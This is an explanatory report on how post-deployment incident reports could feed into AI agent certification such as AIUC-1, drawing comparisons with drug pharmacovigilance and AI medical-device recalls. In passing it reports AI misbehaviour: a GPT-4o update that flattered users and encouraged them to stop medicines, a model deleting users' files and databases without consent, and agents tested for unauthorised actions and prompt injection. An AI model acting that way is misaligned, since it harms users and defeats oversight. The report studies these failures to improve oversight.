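# How incident reports should affect the certification of AI behaviour

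## What a certificate of AI behaviour says and why it needs reports from use

A certificate is a statement by an independent organisation, the certification body, that a named product, service or company met a published set of requirements. Manufacturers have long had their electrical goods and the way they run their factories certified. Since 2025 companies have also been able to get a certificate for an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking its own actions, such as looking up an account or issuing a refund. A bank that wants to buy such an agent can then see that someone other than the seller has tried to make it misbehave.

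After testing ends, a popular agent may hold more conversations in a morning than its testers held with it in a year, and failures too rare to appear in the tests will appear in use. Customers, employees and outside researchers notice and report some of these failures. Their reports are evidence about whether the certificate is still true, and somebody has to decide how much evidence, and of what quality, is enough to restrict or withdraw the certificate.

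### Who does what

Certification involves four activities: writing the requirements, testing or auditing against them, issuing the certificate, and relying on it. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, wrote the requirements for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on the management of AI. Certification bodies audit companies and issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the certification body BSI lists three such accreditations for its own ISO/IEC 42001 work. Those who rely on the certificate are mostly corporate buyers, who often see little more of the evidence than a badge on the seller's website.

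Every certificate also has a scope, which is the model version, tools, settings and uses it covers. A certificate for an agent that answers questions about opening hours is no evidence of how the same agent will behave once its owner connects it to the payment system.

### A certificate for the organisation

For ISO/IEC 42001 certification, an auditor examines a company's AI management system, not the model itself. The management system consists of the policies, risk assessments, records and reviews the company uses to govern its AI. The American testing company UL Solutions tells customers in its *Service Terms* (2026) that its ISO/IEC 42001 service certifies no product, application or output, and that the certificate does not guarantee the safety or performance of any AI system. The certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

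Suppose an airline holds this certificate and its booking agent starts inventing refund rules. The auditor asked whether the airline assesses risks, validates its models and monitors them in operation. If the airline does all of that competently, the invented rules need not count against the certificate, because it covers how the airline manages its models and not the agent itself.

The certificate still has some bearing on reports from use, because UL Solutions asks for evidence of monitoring at each surveillance audit, and a certificate holder that monitors nothing will have little to report. Holders must also notify UL Solutions before they deploy a material change to a model the certificate covers. The terms do not require them to report an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, but they leave further obligations to a separate set of programme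 requirements.

### A certificate that rests on tests: AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certificate for a particular AI agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company governs AI in general, and that AIUC-1 complements it by covering whether the company operates one specific agent responsibly.

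AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, filed in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), describes how the work is divided. External auditors assess a company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. AIUC also wrote the standard. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser adds that AIUC accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that the certificate gives access to, an arrangement whose incentives matter most when a certificate comes into doubt. Insurers are therefore among those who rely on the result. Fortune (2025) reported that agents that pass could get better insurance terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags.

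In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear counts 51 requirements in the standard, divided into 130 controls, half of which are mandatory. Limebear writes for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Which of them apply depends on what the agent can do.

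AIUC's filing shows what evidence a requirement calls for, using the example of an agent that makes a refund it has no authority to make. To confirm that safeguards exist, the auditor looks for a configuration that limits the agent to approved tools, for caps on transactions, and for a log of every tool call. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its intended scope, which gives some idea of whether the safeguards work.

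The process usually takes four to eight weeks. The company and its assessors agree on the scope, then find and close the gaps in the company's safeguards. AIUC then tests the production system for hallucinations (invented statements presented as fact), data leaks, harmful outputs, unsafe tool calls and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Before the company receives its certificate, it repairs the weaknesses that the tests expose, according to *AIUC-1 Certification Services* by Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

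The certificate lasts 12 months. Under the standard's July 2026 release, outside experts must test the agent at least every three months for harmful and out-of-scope outputs, hallucinations, unsafe tool calls and any other high risks on the company's list. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, describes these tests as a condition of keeping the certificate valid. Auditors recheck all the controls once a year, and AIUC may revise the standard every quarter.

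A buyer therefore has several dates to check, and Zeltser advises asking for the latest quarterly results because he thinks the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns that the seller chooses which agent to certify and with which tools and data, so if the scope is given as "the agent", with no model version, it probably does not cover what the buyer will use. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that keeps a public registry of security assurances, now lets companies in the registry add AIUC-1 to their entries. This makes certificate holders easier to find, but the detail Zeltser wants is in the audit report.

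### How much a clean test can prove

AIUC-1 comes much closer to addressing a buyer's question than a management certificate does. But simple arithmetic limits what any affordable number of tests can establish.

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and the agent passes every one. If its true failure rate is *p* per trial, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

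(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. An agent with a failure rate above this bound would have failed at least once in more than 19 out of 20 such rounds of testing. Lower rates remain compatible with the clean record.

The table applies the formula to an agent that holds 10 million conversations a day, counting each conversation as one trial.

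| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 417 | 0.72% | 72,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 1,500 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

An agent that passes 5,000 trials without a failure could thus still fail 6,000 times a day. It could also never fail, since the bound is an upper limit on the failure rate rather than an estimate of it, and the tests cannot show which is the case.

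The row for 417 trials comes from the ElevenLabs figures. If the 5,835 tests were spread evenly over the 14 risk categories, each category would have about 417. Limebear gives the number of tests but not the number passed. If the agents passed them all, the bound for the whole set would be about 0.05%. For a buyer who cares about one category, such as leaks of personal data, only the tests in that category are relevant, and the bound would be 14 times as high.

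Retesting is of limited help. Four quarterly rounds of 5,000 trials without a failure would lower the bound to 0.015%, but only if the agent stayed the same all year, and providers often change the underlying model. To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million trials without a failure, which is equivalent to three full days of the agent's real traffic.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and are a random sample of the conversations the agent will have, but adversarial tests meet neither condition. A tester learns little more from a hundred rewordings of one attack than from the first few. The sampling problem is worse. Limebear explains that each AIUC-1 simulation is modelled on a real AI incident, which is a sensible way to choose tests but a poor way to estimate a failure rate. Most customers are not attacking the agent, so it may fail much less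 often in ordinary use than in the tests. But the tests leave out any kind of failure that nobody has yet recorded, so an agent with a perfect score could still fail that way every day. The bound of 3/*n* applies only to the population from which the testers drew their trials, which differs from the conversations the public will have with the agent.

Repairs before certification weaken the inference further. If the company fixes the problems found in the first round of testing and the agent then passes the same prompts, the second result mainly shows that the repair worked on those prompts.

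A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of appearing in 5,000 random trials. At 10 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. If one in a hundred affected customers complains, the company will receive about one complaint a day about a fault that its testers would most likely have missed. Only real use provides a large enough sample to expose failures this rare, and an organisation will find them only if it collects complaints and acts on them.

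### From a report to a decision

For those complaints to reach the certificate, six things have to happen in order:

1. Somebody reports unsafe behaviour.
2. An analyst finds a signal, a pattern in the reports that suggests a new or changed risk and calls for investigation.
3. An investigator reproduces the behaviour, or otherwise confirms that there is a fault in the certified system.
4. The provider or deployer fixes it.
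5. A tester checks that the fix works and has not broken something else.
6. The certification body decides whether to keep, restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

AIUC-1 contains parts of the first five, nearly all of them inside the company that holds the certificate. For reports, the standard has a requirement to collect users' feedback in real time, with tools for reporting problems. AIUC's filing lists this requirement as optional, so a company can hold the certificate without offering that channel. For the search for signals, regular monitoring of the agent's outputs across risk categories is also optional, although a separate control on adversarial attacks provides for quarterly reviews that look for patterns in past incidents.

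Investigation is better supported, because companies must keep logs of what the agent did, partly so that somebody can reconstruct an incident. But root-cause analysis and post-market monitoring, the planned study of a product once it is in use, are part of a quality-management requirement that is also optional.

The standard is most definite about the immediate response. A company must have written plans for security and privacy breaches, harmful outputs that significantly harm customers, and hallucinations that cost customers substantial sums. Each plan names a person in charge and sets out first steps, such as freezing the system or informing customers. The plan for breaches also covers notices to regulators and vendors. The other two plans apply only after serious harm, so neither covers a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but didn't), even when the fault behind it is just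 as bad.

There are two kinds of retesting, and a report triggers neither. Before the company deploys a change that needs formal approval, its own staff test it, which would catch some bad fixes. Independent testers work to a quarterly schedule, so a fault that a customer reports the week after one round can wait almost three months for the next. Even then, the testers will find it only if somebody has included a test for it.

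The chain breaks at the sixth step. The requirements and controls in the July 2026 release do not oblige a company to tell AIUC or its auditor about an incident, and they do not provide for reopening a certificate because of one. AIUC keeps its rules for maintaining a certificate in a separate document, which may add such a duty. UL Solutions can already attach conditions to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or suspend it. Under its service terms, a change that the holder makes to its system triggers a decision on whether to do so, but a complaint from a user does not.

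Real AI incidents do reach AIUC-1 by another route, since Sensiba notes that the standard's quarterly revisions take account of them. A failure at one company can then become a test for all the others some months later, much as accident investigations feed into building codes. This is valuable, but in the meantime it doesn't help the people using the agent that failed. That agent keeps its certificate unless the next tests or audit happen to catch the fault.

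AIUC has advised the Financial Stability Board that a material incident or near miss should be among the events that lead a bank to reassess an AI system. The bank would retest the affected parts and record whether the system is approved, restricted or suspended. AIUC also proposes a common way of classifying incidents, including how each came to light, what the company did about it and what the reassessment found. These proposals concern a bank's own decision to keep using a system, which AIUC distinguishes from certification. A similar rule could link certificates to incident reports, but AIUC does not propose that a certificate should depend on the same events.

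## How medicine turns reports into regulatory action

Drug trials miss rare reactions, just as tests of an AI agent miss rare failures, so regulators keep collecting evidence after they approve a drug. This work of detecting, assessing and preventing harm from approved medicines is called pharmacovigilance. Unlike AIUC-1, it has a complete process that leads from one person's complaint to a decision about the product.

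### One report's way through the system

Suppose a man starts taking vortioxetine, an antidepressant, and a week later hallucinates people in his kitchen. If he tells his doctor, she can report the case without knowing whether the drug caused it. The relevant rules are in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), the European edition of an international text, which took effect in the EU in March 2026. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence in a patient who has taken a product, whatever its cause. It is an adverse reaction if a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. For reporting purposes, an event that somebody reports unprompted counts as a suspected reaction even if the reporter gives no opinion on the cause.

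A valid report needs only four items:

- an identifiable reporter
- an identifiable patient
- a suspect product
- a reaction, or another observation such as an overdose or a lack of effect

If an item is missing, the company has to try to get it. This low threshold lets weak suspicions into the system and leaves the sorting to people who can compare many cases.

The reporting deadline depends on how serious the reaction was. A reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, causes or prolongs a hospital stay, or results in disability or a birth defect. Doctors can also class other important medical events as serious. A company must report serious cases within 15 days and, in the EU, other cases within 90 days.

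The doctor's report ends up in EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions, which received about 1.77 million reports in 2025. Manufacturers sent 86% of them and national regulators sent the rest, according to figures in the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). European patients were the original source of only about 6%. Manufacturers are the main channel, much as they are for AI agents, but a public authority also holds the reports and searches them.

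Reports have to use the same terms before anyone can search them. Coders translate phrases such as "saw people in the kitchen" into standard terms from a medical dictionary, and match the drug name the doctor wrote to a product and its active substance. In 2025 agency staff recoded over 84,000 product and substance terms, since a drug that appears under five spellings looks like five drugs with few reports each. They also assessed about 203,000 pairs of possible duplicates. If the patient, the doctor and the manufacturer all report the same hallucinations, an analyst who misses the overlap will count three patients.

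Software then screens the database and produces a monitoring report for each substance, usually every month or every three months. It looks for disproportionality, meaning that a reaction makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. When the share is unusually large, a human reviewer reads the cases. If the reaction is hallucinations, for example, the reviewer checks whether they began after the first dose, whether they stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether the patient was taking anything else known to cause them.

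In 2025, the agency's team reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. It closed 74% of them, kept 8% under observation and had not finished reviewing 15%. It sent 33, about 3%, to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, the EU's expert panel on drug safety. National regulators sent another 27. A possible link between vortioxetine and hallucinations was among the 60 signals the committee took up that year, and the committee recommended changing the product information that doctors and patients read.

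| Stage in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,765,581 |
| Individual patients' cases in those reports | 1,132,706 |
| Potential signals the agency reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| Signals the risk committee assessed | 60 |
| Recommended changes to product information | 26 |

The rows do not form a strict funnel, so dividing the top row by the bottom one, which gives 68,000, does not show how many reports a label change requires. The agency's 1,201 potential signals concern only medicines that the EU authorises centrally, and almost a third came from the scientific literature, other regulators and similar sources. Many reports describe reactions already on the label, and these still help to show whether a known reaction is becoming more frequent or more severe.

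According to the same annual report, from February 2018 the EU had manufacturers of selected substances monitor EudraVigilance and notify regulators of any signal they found. By the end of 2025 they had sent 61 stand-alone notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU has now ended the scheme. Companies also report safety findings by other routes, so the count does not measure everything they noticed. Still, one confirmed signal in almost eight years is a poor result, and a reason not to leave the search for signals to certificate holders alone.

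### The range of possible actions

For 12 of the 60 signals, including a suspected link between high-dose folic acid and cancer, the committee decided that routine monitoring was enough. Another 21 were still open at the end of the year. The 26 changes to product information concerned side effects ranging from mild, such as eyelash growth caused by a cancer drug, to serious. For clozapine, an antipsychotic that can destroy white blood cells, the agency also had a letter sent directly to health professionals. In other years, signals have led to new safety studies or revised plans for managing a drug's risks.

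The remaining signal, for the vaccine Ixchiq, led to a referral, a formal review of whether a product's benefits still outweigh its risks. Ixchiq is a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease. Elderly people had fallen seriously ill after vaccination, and within four months American and European regulators had between them used nearly every tool they have.

On 9 May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that nobody aged 60 or over receive the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq while they investigated. A week later, according to the FDA's timeline, the agency notified the manufacturer that the label had to change. The FDA and the manufacturer discussed the wording through June and July, with extensions. On 6 August the FDA approved the new label and lifted the pause. Later that month it suspended the licence,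 as CIDRAP's *FDA suspends license for chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns* reported.

European regulators, by contrast, decided in July to lift the ban on vaccinating people aged 65 and over that they had imposed during their review. They instead limited the vaccine's use for everyone to situations where there is a significant risk of chikungunya, and only after careful consideration of the benefits and risks (European Medicines Agency, *Ixchiq*, 2025).

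This case suggests two lessons for certificates. First, a temporary restriction can be valuable. The pause came 89 days before the new label and protected the group that seemed most at risk while the facts were still uncertain. Second, the regulators considered benefit as well as harm. The FDA cited more than 20 serious events resembling chikungunya, with 21 hospitalisations and three deaths, but it also objected that no confirmatory study had yet verified the vaccine's clinical benefit. The European regulators thought the vaccine worth keeping where the disease is a real threat. A certification body with only a list of failures would lack the evidence about benefit that these regulators considered.

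The FDA attributed one of the deaths directly to the vaccine because a test of the patient's spinal fluid had found the vaccine strain of the virus. Most drug reports contain no evidence this conclusive. A single case with physical evidence of the cause can be stronger evidence than many cases without it.

### How well the system works

Most adverse drug reactions never reach the database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for reactions, and examined how many of those reactions had reached the ordinary reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

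That spread matters as much as the median. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions. At 82%, it represents between five and six, and at 98%, it represents 50. An analyst estimating the number of injured patients from the number of reports therefore has to choose a multiplier from a range whose highest value is nine times its lowest.

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report severe reactions more reliably than others. In the general practice studies that made the comparison, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In the hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review of hospital practice, cites an extreme case from Canada involving toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction that is hard to overlook because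 the skin comes away in sheets. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years, or about 27, were reported to the national programme. An Australian hospital did far better, with reports for about 72% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so low reporting is not inevitable.

Much of the evidence is old, but *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a recent scoping review, still finds researchers describing under-reporting across settings. It also notes that many signals begin with a clinician who decides that an event might be important and worth reporting. The system can work with a low reporting rate as long as enough clinicians do this, since a pattern can show up in a small fraction of the cases. But when the rate is low, the absence of reports of liver damage, for example, is very weak evidence that a drug does not damage livers.

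Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or their products) that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They counted three kinds of later action, which were withdrawals for safety reasons, safety communications, and new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American label. Over a median of almost 12 years, 32% of the products were subject to at least one such action, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). Only three of the 123 actions were withdrawals.

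Regulators accept some uncertainty at approval because they expect to learn more later, so the need for a serious correction in about a third of cases does not mean the approval process is broken. They usually respond by narrowing or qualifying what they said about the product. The study does not show how many of the 123 actions began with a report from a doctor or patient rather than a new trial, so it is better evidence of how much regulators miss at approval than of how well reporting works.

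It also shows how slow the learning can be. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years, by which time a 12-month AI certificate would have come up for renewal four times. Smaller corrections, such as label updates, come sooner. In *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the side effects from 17,763 versions of EU drug labels and checked the results by hand. Half the products had their first label update within about two years of approval. Of all the side effects now listed for products still on the market, 25.5% were added after approval.

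Kefala and colleagues put the gap between a safety signal and a label change at up to several months. Ixchiq's label change is consistent with that, taking 82 days from the FDA's notice to the approved wording after regulators had already identified the risk. Most of the 4.2 years in the American study must therefore pass earlier, while enough patients use a drug, some are harmed, and someone notices and reports it. An AI agent with millions of conversations a day can reach enough users within hours, but that scale doesn't shorten the last step unless people report the harm.

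### Medical devices that contain AI

Some AI products are already subject to a version of this system because they are medical devices. The FDA has authorised well over a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries to the agency. The rules also cover malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again, so a near miss can be reportable. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

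If a device breaks the FDA's rules, the manufacturer corrects or removes it, and the agency calls either step a recall. Class I recalls concern products with a reasonable chance of causing serious health problems or death, while class III recalls concern products unlikely to cause any harm. A software recall may be just an update, with the product staying in use.

In a 2025 research letter in JAMA Health Forum, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. A Reuters investigation, published in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), cites the letter. One likely reason for the early recalls is that most AI devices reach the market without being tested on patients. Manufacturers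 instead show that their device resembles an earlier one, which may have had no AI in it. The first users are then left to find faults that a trial might have exposed.

The reports themselves are harder to interpret. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The others may be about parts unrelated to AI, such as cables and batteries, or the people who filed them may not have known that an algorithm was involved.

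Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* covers only stand-alone AI software, where that ambiguity is smaller. Hardian, a consultancy on medical-device regulation, searched MAUDE and the recall records by product category. In ten categories, which include software that searches scans for cancers and fractures, it found 244 authorised devices and no adverse event reports or recalls. Hardian thinks it unlikely that these products are unused or never fail, and concludes that neither users nor manufacturers report the failures. That is the most plausible explanation, but there may be another reason. A cancer detector with a published accuracy of 95% is expected to miss some cancers, so a manufacturer can regard each miss as the product working as described. Hardian thinks a missed cancer should be reportable, but even if it were, one miss would reveal little. A miss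 rate above the published one would count against the approval, but a system built around single events is badly suited to detecting it.

The reports that do exist come largely from a few conscientious companies. The maker of RayStation, which is used to plan radiotherapy, reported over 90 small problems itself and resolved them without a recall. HeartFlow, which simulates blood flow in the heart, regularly reviews its own results and reports possible misses to the FDA. Ranking products by their number of reports would place these two among the most dangerous. If a certification body suspended certificates on that basis, other companies would soon learn not to report their problems.

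### Before and after an update: the TruDi case

The TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, seems at first to offer a clean comparison of a device before and after machine learning. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on sale for about three years. By then the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found that by November 2025 the FDA had received reports of at least 100 more malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people had allegedly been hurt, including one who leaked spinal fluid from the nose, one whose skull was punctured at the base by a surgeon, and two who had strokes after damage to a major artery.

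Reports rose roughly ninefold after the update, from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). This doesn't show whether the risk per operation changed, because Reuters gives no figure for how many operations used TruDi in either period. If surgeons used it about nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation stayed about the same. Reporting habits may also have changed. Two stroke patients sued, and lawsuits can prompt other hospitals to re-examine their own cases. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event. Integra LifeSciences bought Acclarent in 2024, and a new owner may be stricter or laxer about which incidents it reports.

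Even a real rise in the risk per operation would not prove that the AI was responsible. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest safe path between two points. Most of the alleged injuries involved wrong information about where the surgeon's instruments were. Investigators would have to examine how the system works to learn whether the new software affected that tracking, because they can't determine this by counting reports.

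Integra says that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. This is a fair comment on the total but a less convincing one on the individual reports, since many of them describe a specific error that would explain the injury. A nine-fold rise, together with a consistent account of the mechanism, is a strong signal and a good reason to investigate. An investigator would want the number of operations in each period, the record of similar devices without AI over the same years, the software version and active features in each reported case, and a replay of the operation if the system stored its data. Some of the evidence is in court files under a protective order. Both lawsuits are ongoing, and Acclarent denies their allegations.

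At least 16 reports claimed that the AI in Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found one real miss, and it attributed some of the others to the way the data were displayed. If Medtronic is right, the reports overstated the AI's failures sixteen-fold. But Medtronic sells the monitors, and it declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case. The FDA is also less able to check such answers than it was, because its main unit for assessing AI in devices lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025.

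### What is different about a general AI model

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends building a reporting system for general AI modelled on those in medicine and transport. However, general AI lacks several features of drugs that make such a system workable, and their absence would affect every step from report to decision.

A drug usually has a prescriber, who is trained, knows what else the patient takes and has some idea of what a reaction looks like. A customer who asks an airline's AI agent about refunds has no such person to help her. She may never learn that the answer was wrong, and if she does, she probably cannot tell which company's model produced it. She would find it difficult to fill in the four items of a valid drug report. She can describe what happened, but the "product" is a combination of a model, its instructions and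 its tools, which only the airline and its supplier can identify.

A drug is also a fixed substance. Tablets from 2019 and 2026 contain the same molecule, so regulators can add up reports over many years until a rare reaction stands out. A model may change several times in one year under an unchanged name, and reports about the old version may not apply to the new one. TruDi is a mild example, with one large change in seven years. (The FDA lets some device manufacturers agree on planned changes in advance, which at least puts a date and a description on them.)

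A general AI model also has more varied uses than a medicine. A medicine is approved for specific purposes, and although doctors also prescribe it for others, most patients take it for a handful of conditions. The same general model may draft contracts in one company and answer patients' questions in another. Gailmard and colleagues point out that companies that adapt a model for their own purposes can introduce new risks without meaning to, or weaken its safety features. A failure in one deployment may therefore come from the model itself, which would cast doubt on every certificate covering an agent built on it, or from a local setting that affects nobody else.

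AI has two large advantages over medicine. Pharmacovigilance depends on reports because nobody can observe what happens inside millions of patients, but the company that runs an AI agent can record every conversation and every action the agent takes, as AIUC-1 already requires in part. When a customer complains that the agent invented a refund rule, an analyst with access to those logs can search a month of conversations for similar failures. The analyst then knows how many failures there were and how many uses, both of which are missing in the TruDi case. Under-reporting also matters much less, because a single report is enough to start the search. Some failures, such as a plausible but false answer, are still hard to find in a log, even in a deliberate search.

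The other advantage is that a tester can repeat the incident many times, which a doctor cannot ethically do with a patient who hallucinated after taking a drug. She can send the same request to the same model a thousand times in an afternoon to see how often the failure recurs, then change one instruction and do it again. For this she needs the exact version that failed, with its original settings and tools. If the provider has retired that version by the time the complaint arrives, she may have only the log to work from.

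## Who reports unsafe AI behaviour, to whom and by when

Someone who sees an AI agent misbehave can report it to several places, but in most of them nobody has a duty to act on the report. Doctors, by contrast, know where to report a suspected drug reaction.

| Channel | Who can report | What it usually records | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Anyone who uses the system | A rating or comment, sometimes with the conversation | Nobody, unless a contract or certificate requires it |
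| Deployer to provider | The business that uses the system | Local instructions, tools and transcripts | Mostly a matter of contract |
| Automated monitoring | The provider's or deployer's own software | Suspicious conversations and actions | The company's staff, under its own rules |
| Public databases | Anyone, or software that collects news | A summary of the event, with press coverage | Nobody |
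| Regulators | Companies that the law names | The harm, its likely cause and the remedy | The company must investigate; the regulator may |

### Users, deployers and monitors

In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. People soon posted examples of the new version endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging users to stop taking their medicines, and by 29 April the company had reversed the update. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, take this as evidence that users notice things that testers miss. They also recognise that the example is limited, because the fault affected almost everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. An agent that gives wrong advice only to passengers who fly with an oxygen cylinder will not provoke a similar outcry, even if the advice is dangerous.

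Reports to a deployer can be more informative, because the deployer knows how it has set up the AI system. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system whose clinicians use an AI scribe, software that writes up appointments. A clinician's report contains the scribe's text, her corrections and a comment. From many such reports, the hospital system might find that the scribe tends to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule. It can then warn its clinicians and tell the developer.

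Monitoring software can detect unsafe behaviour without a complaint from anyone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers use it in layers. Fast filters screen the model's inputs and outputs during the conversation, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of the logs look for kinds of failure that the filters miss. OpenAI also has models search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood soured, and judge whether ChatGPT's behaviour was the reason. It found such conversations about twice as likely as others to contain misaligned behaviour. These conversations are therefore worth checking, but if one conversation in 10,000 normally contains a problem, doubling the rate still leaves 9,998 in 10,000 without one.

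Human reports are needed even where monitors are in place. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share that monitors miss is probably higher, because the study could not count incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

### Public databases and the missing denominator

Three public databases record AI incidents from around the world, but they define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near harm. AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies, also accepts events that could have caused harm, but only once they are public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "incident" only for harm that has happened and calls potential harm a "hazard". Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, while the OECD's monitor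 gathers news articles automatically.

OECD's entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), for example, describes a model that deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent. An AI wrote the explanation of why this counts as an incident, based on a news article. The entry is a useful tip for a body that has certified a similar agent, but it doesn't help the body estimate how often the model does such things.

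Suppose a model handles *N* conversations, a fraction *p* of them go wrong, and a fraction *c* of those failures end up in the database. If each failure gets its own entry, the expected number of entries is

entries = *N* × *p* × *c*

Readers cannot calculate the failure rate, *p*, from the number of entries alone. Suppose one model has 40 entries and a rival has four. If the model with 40 handles 100 times as many conversations and the press pays equal attention to both, its failure rate is a tenth of its rival's. If journalists are also 20 times as likely to write about its failures, its rate is one two-hundredth of its rival's. The database doesn't record how many conversations each model handles or how likely journalists are to report its failures, so the same 40 entries could come from a very good model or a very bad one.

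The count is also unreliable. One entry can stand for a single failure or for thousands, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring fault should count once or many times. Some entries do not describe a failure of the model. Dai and colleagues give the example of New Orleans police using facial-recognition software that the city had banned, where the harm came from the decision to use it. They conclude that these collections support only rough counts of news events by type and severity.

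The incident databases are more useful for deciding what to test. Testers can write a test for database deletion knowing only that an agent once deleted a database. AIUC-1's simulations already draw on real incidents in this way.

### What a useful report contains

A drug report is valid with four items. An AI report can start with even less, but before anyone can investigate it, somebody has to add the following:

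- the exact version of the model, with the date and time
- the settings, meaning the deployer's instructions, the tools and permissions the agent had, and any safety filters
- the full transcript, including documents the agent read and every action it took
- what the reporter thinks the agent should have done
- the harm, who suffered it and whether it is continuing
- any similar cases, and the number of uses in which they occurred
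- changes that the provider or deployer has made since

The version, settings and transcript matter most in a report, because an investigator who lacks any of them may test a different system from the one that failed. If the airline's agent invented a refund rule on Tuesday and the provider updated the model on Wednesday, a correct answer on Thursday is no evidence that the customer was mistaken.

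No one person has all this information, and the customer has the least. If the complaint form filled in the conversation number automatically, the airline and the provider could find the rest.

Developers can hand over records of an incident only if they have kept them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that governments specify what data developers of the most advanced models must preserve. It also recommends more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action, since a company that finds an intruder in its systems may not know which developer to contact. The objection to keeping everything is privacy, because transcripts contain whatever people typed, including details of their illnesses and debts. Sidhu and colleagues doubt that replacing names with codes is enough to protect these people. Limiting how long records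 are kept and who can see them is a reasonable compromise, but if the retention period is shorter than the time it takes to notice a fault, the records will be gone when an investigator needs them.

### From individual complaints to a judgement about the system

Even a complete report describes one event. Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", which has three requirements:

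- **Reports:** people whom a particular system affects report specific experiences with it.
- **Aggregation:** an administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves.
- **Action:** certain findings lead the administrator to do something about them.

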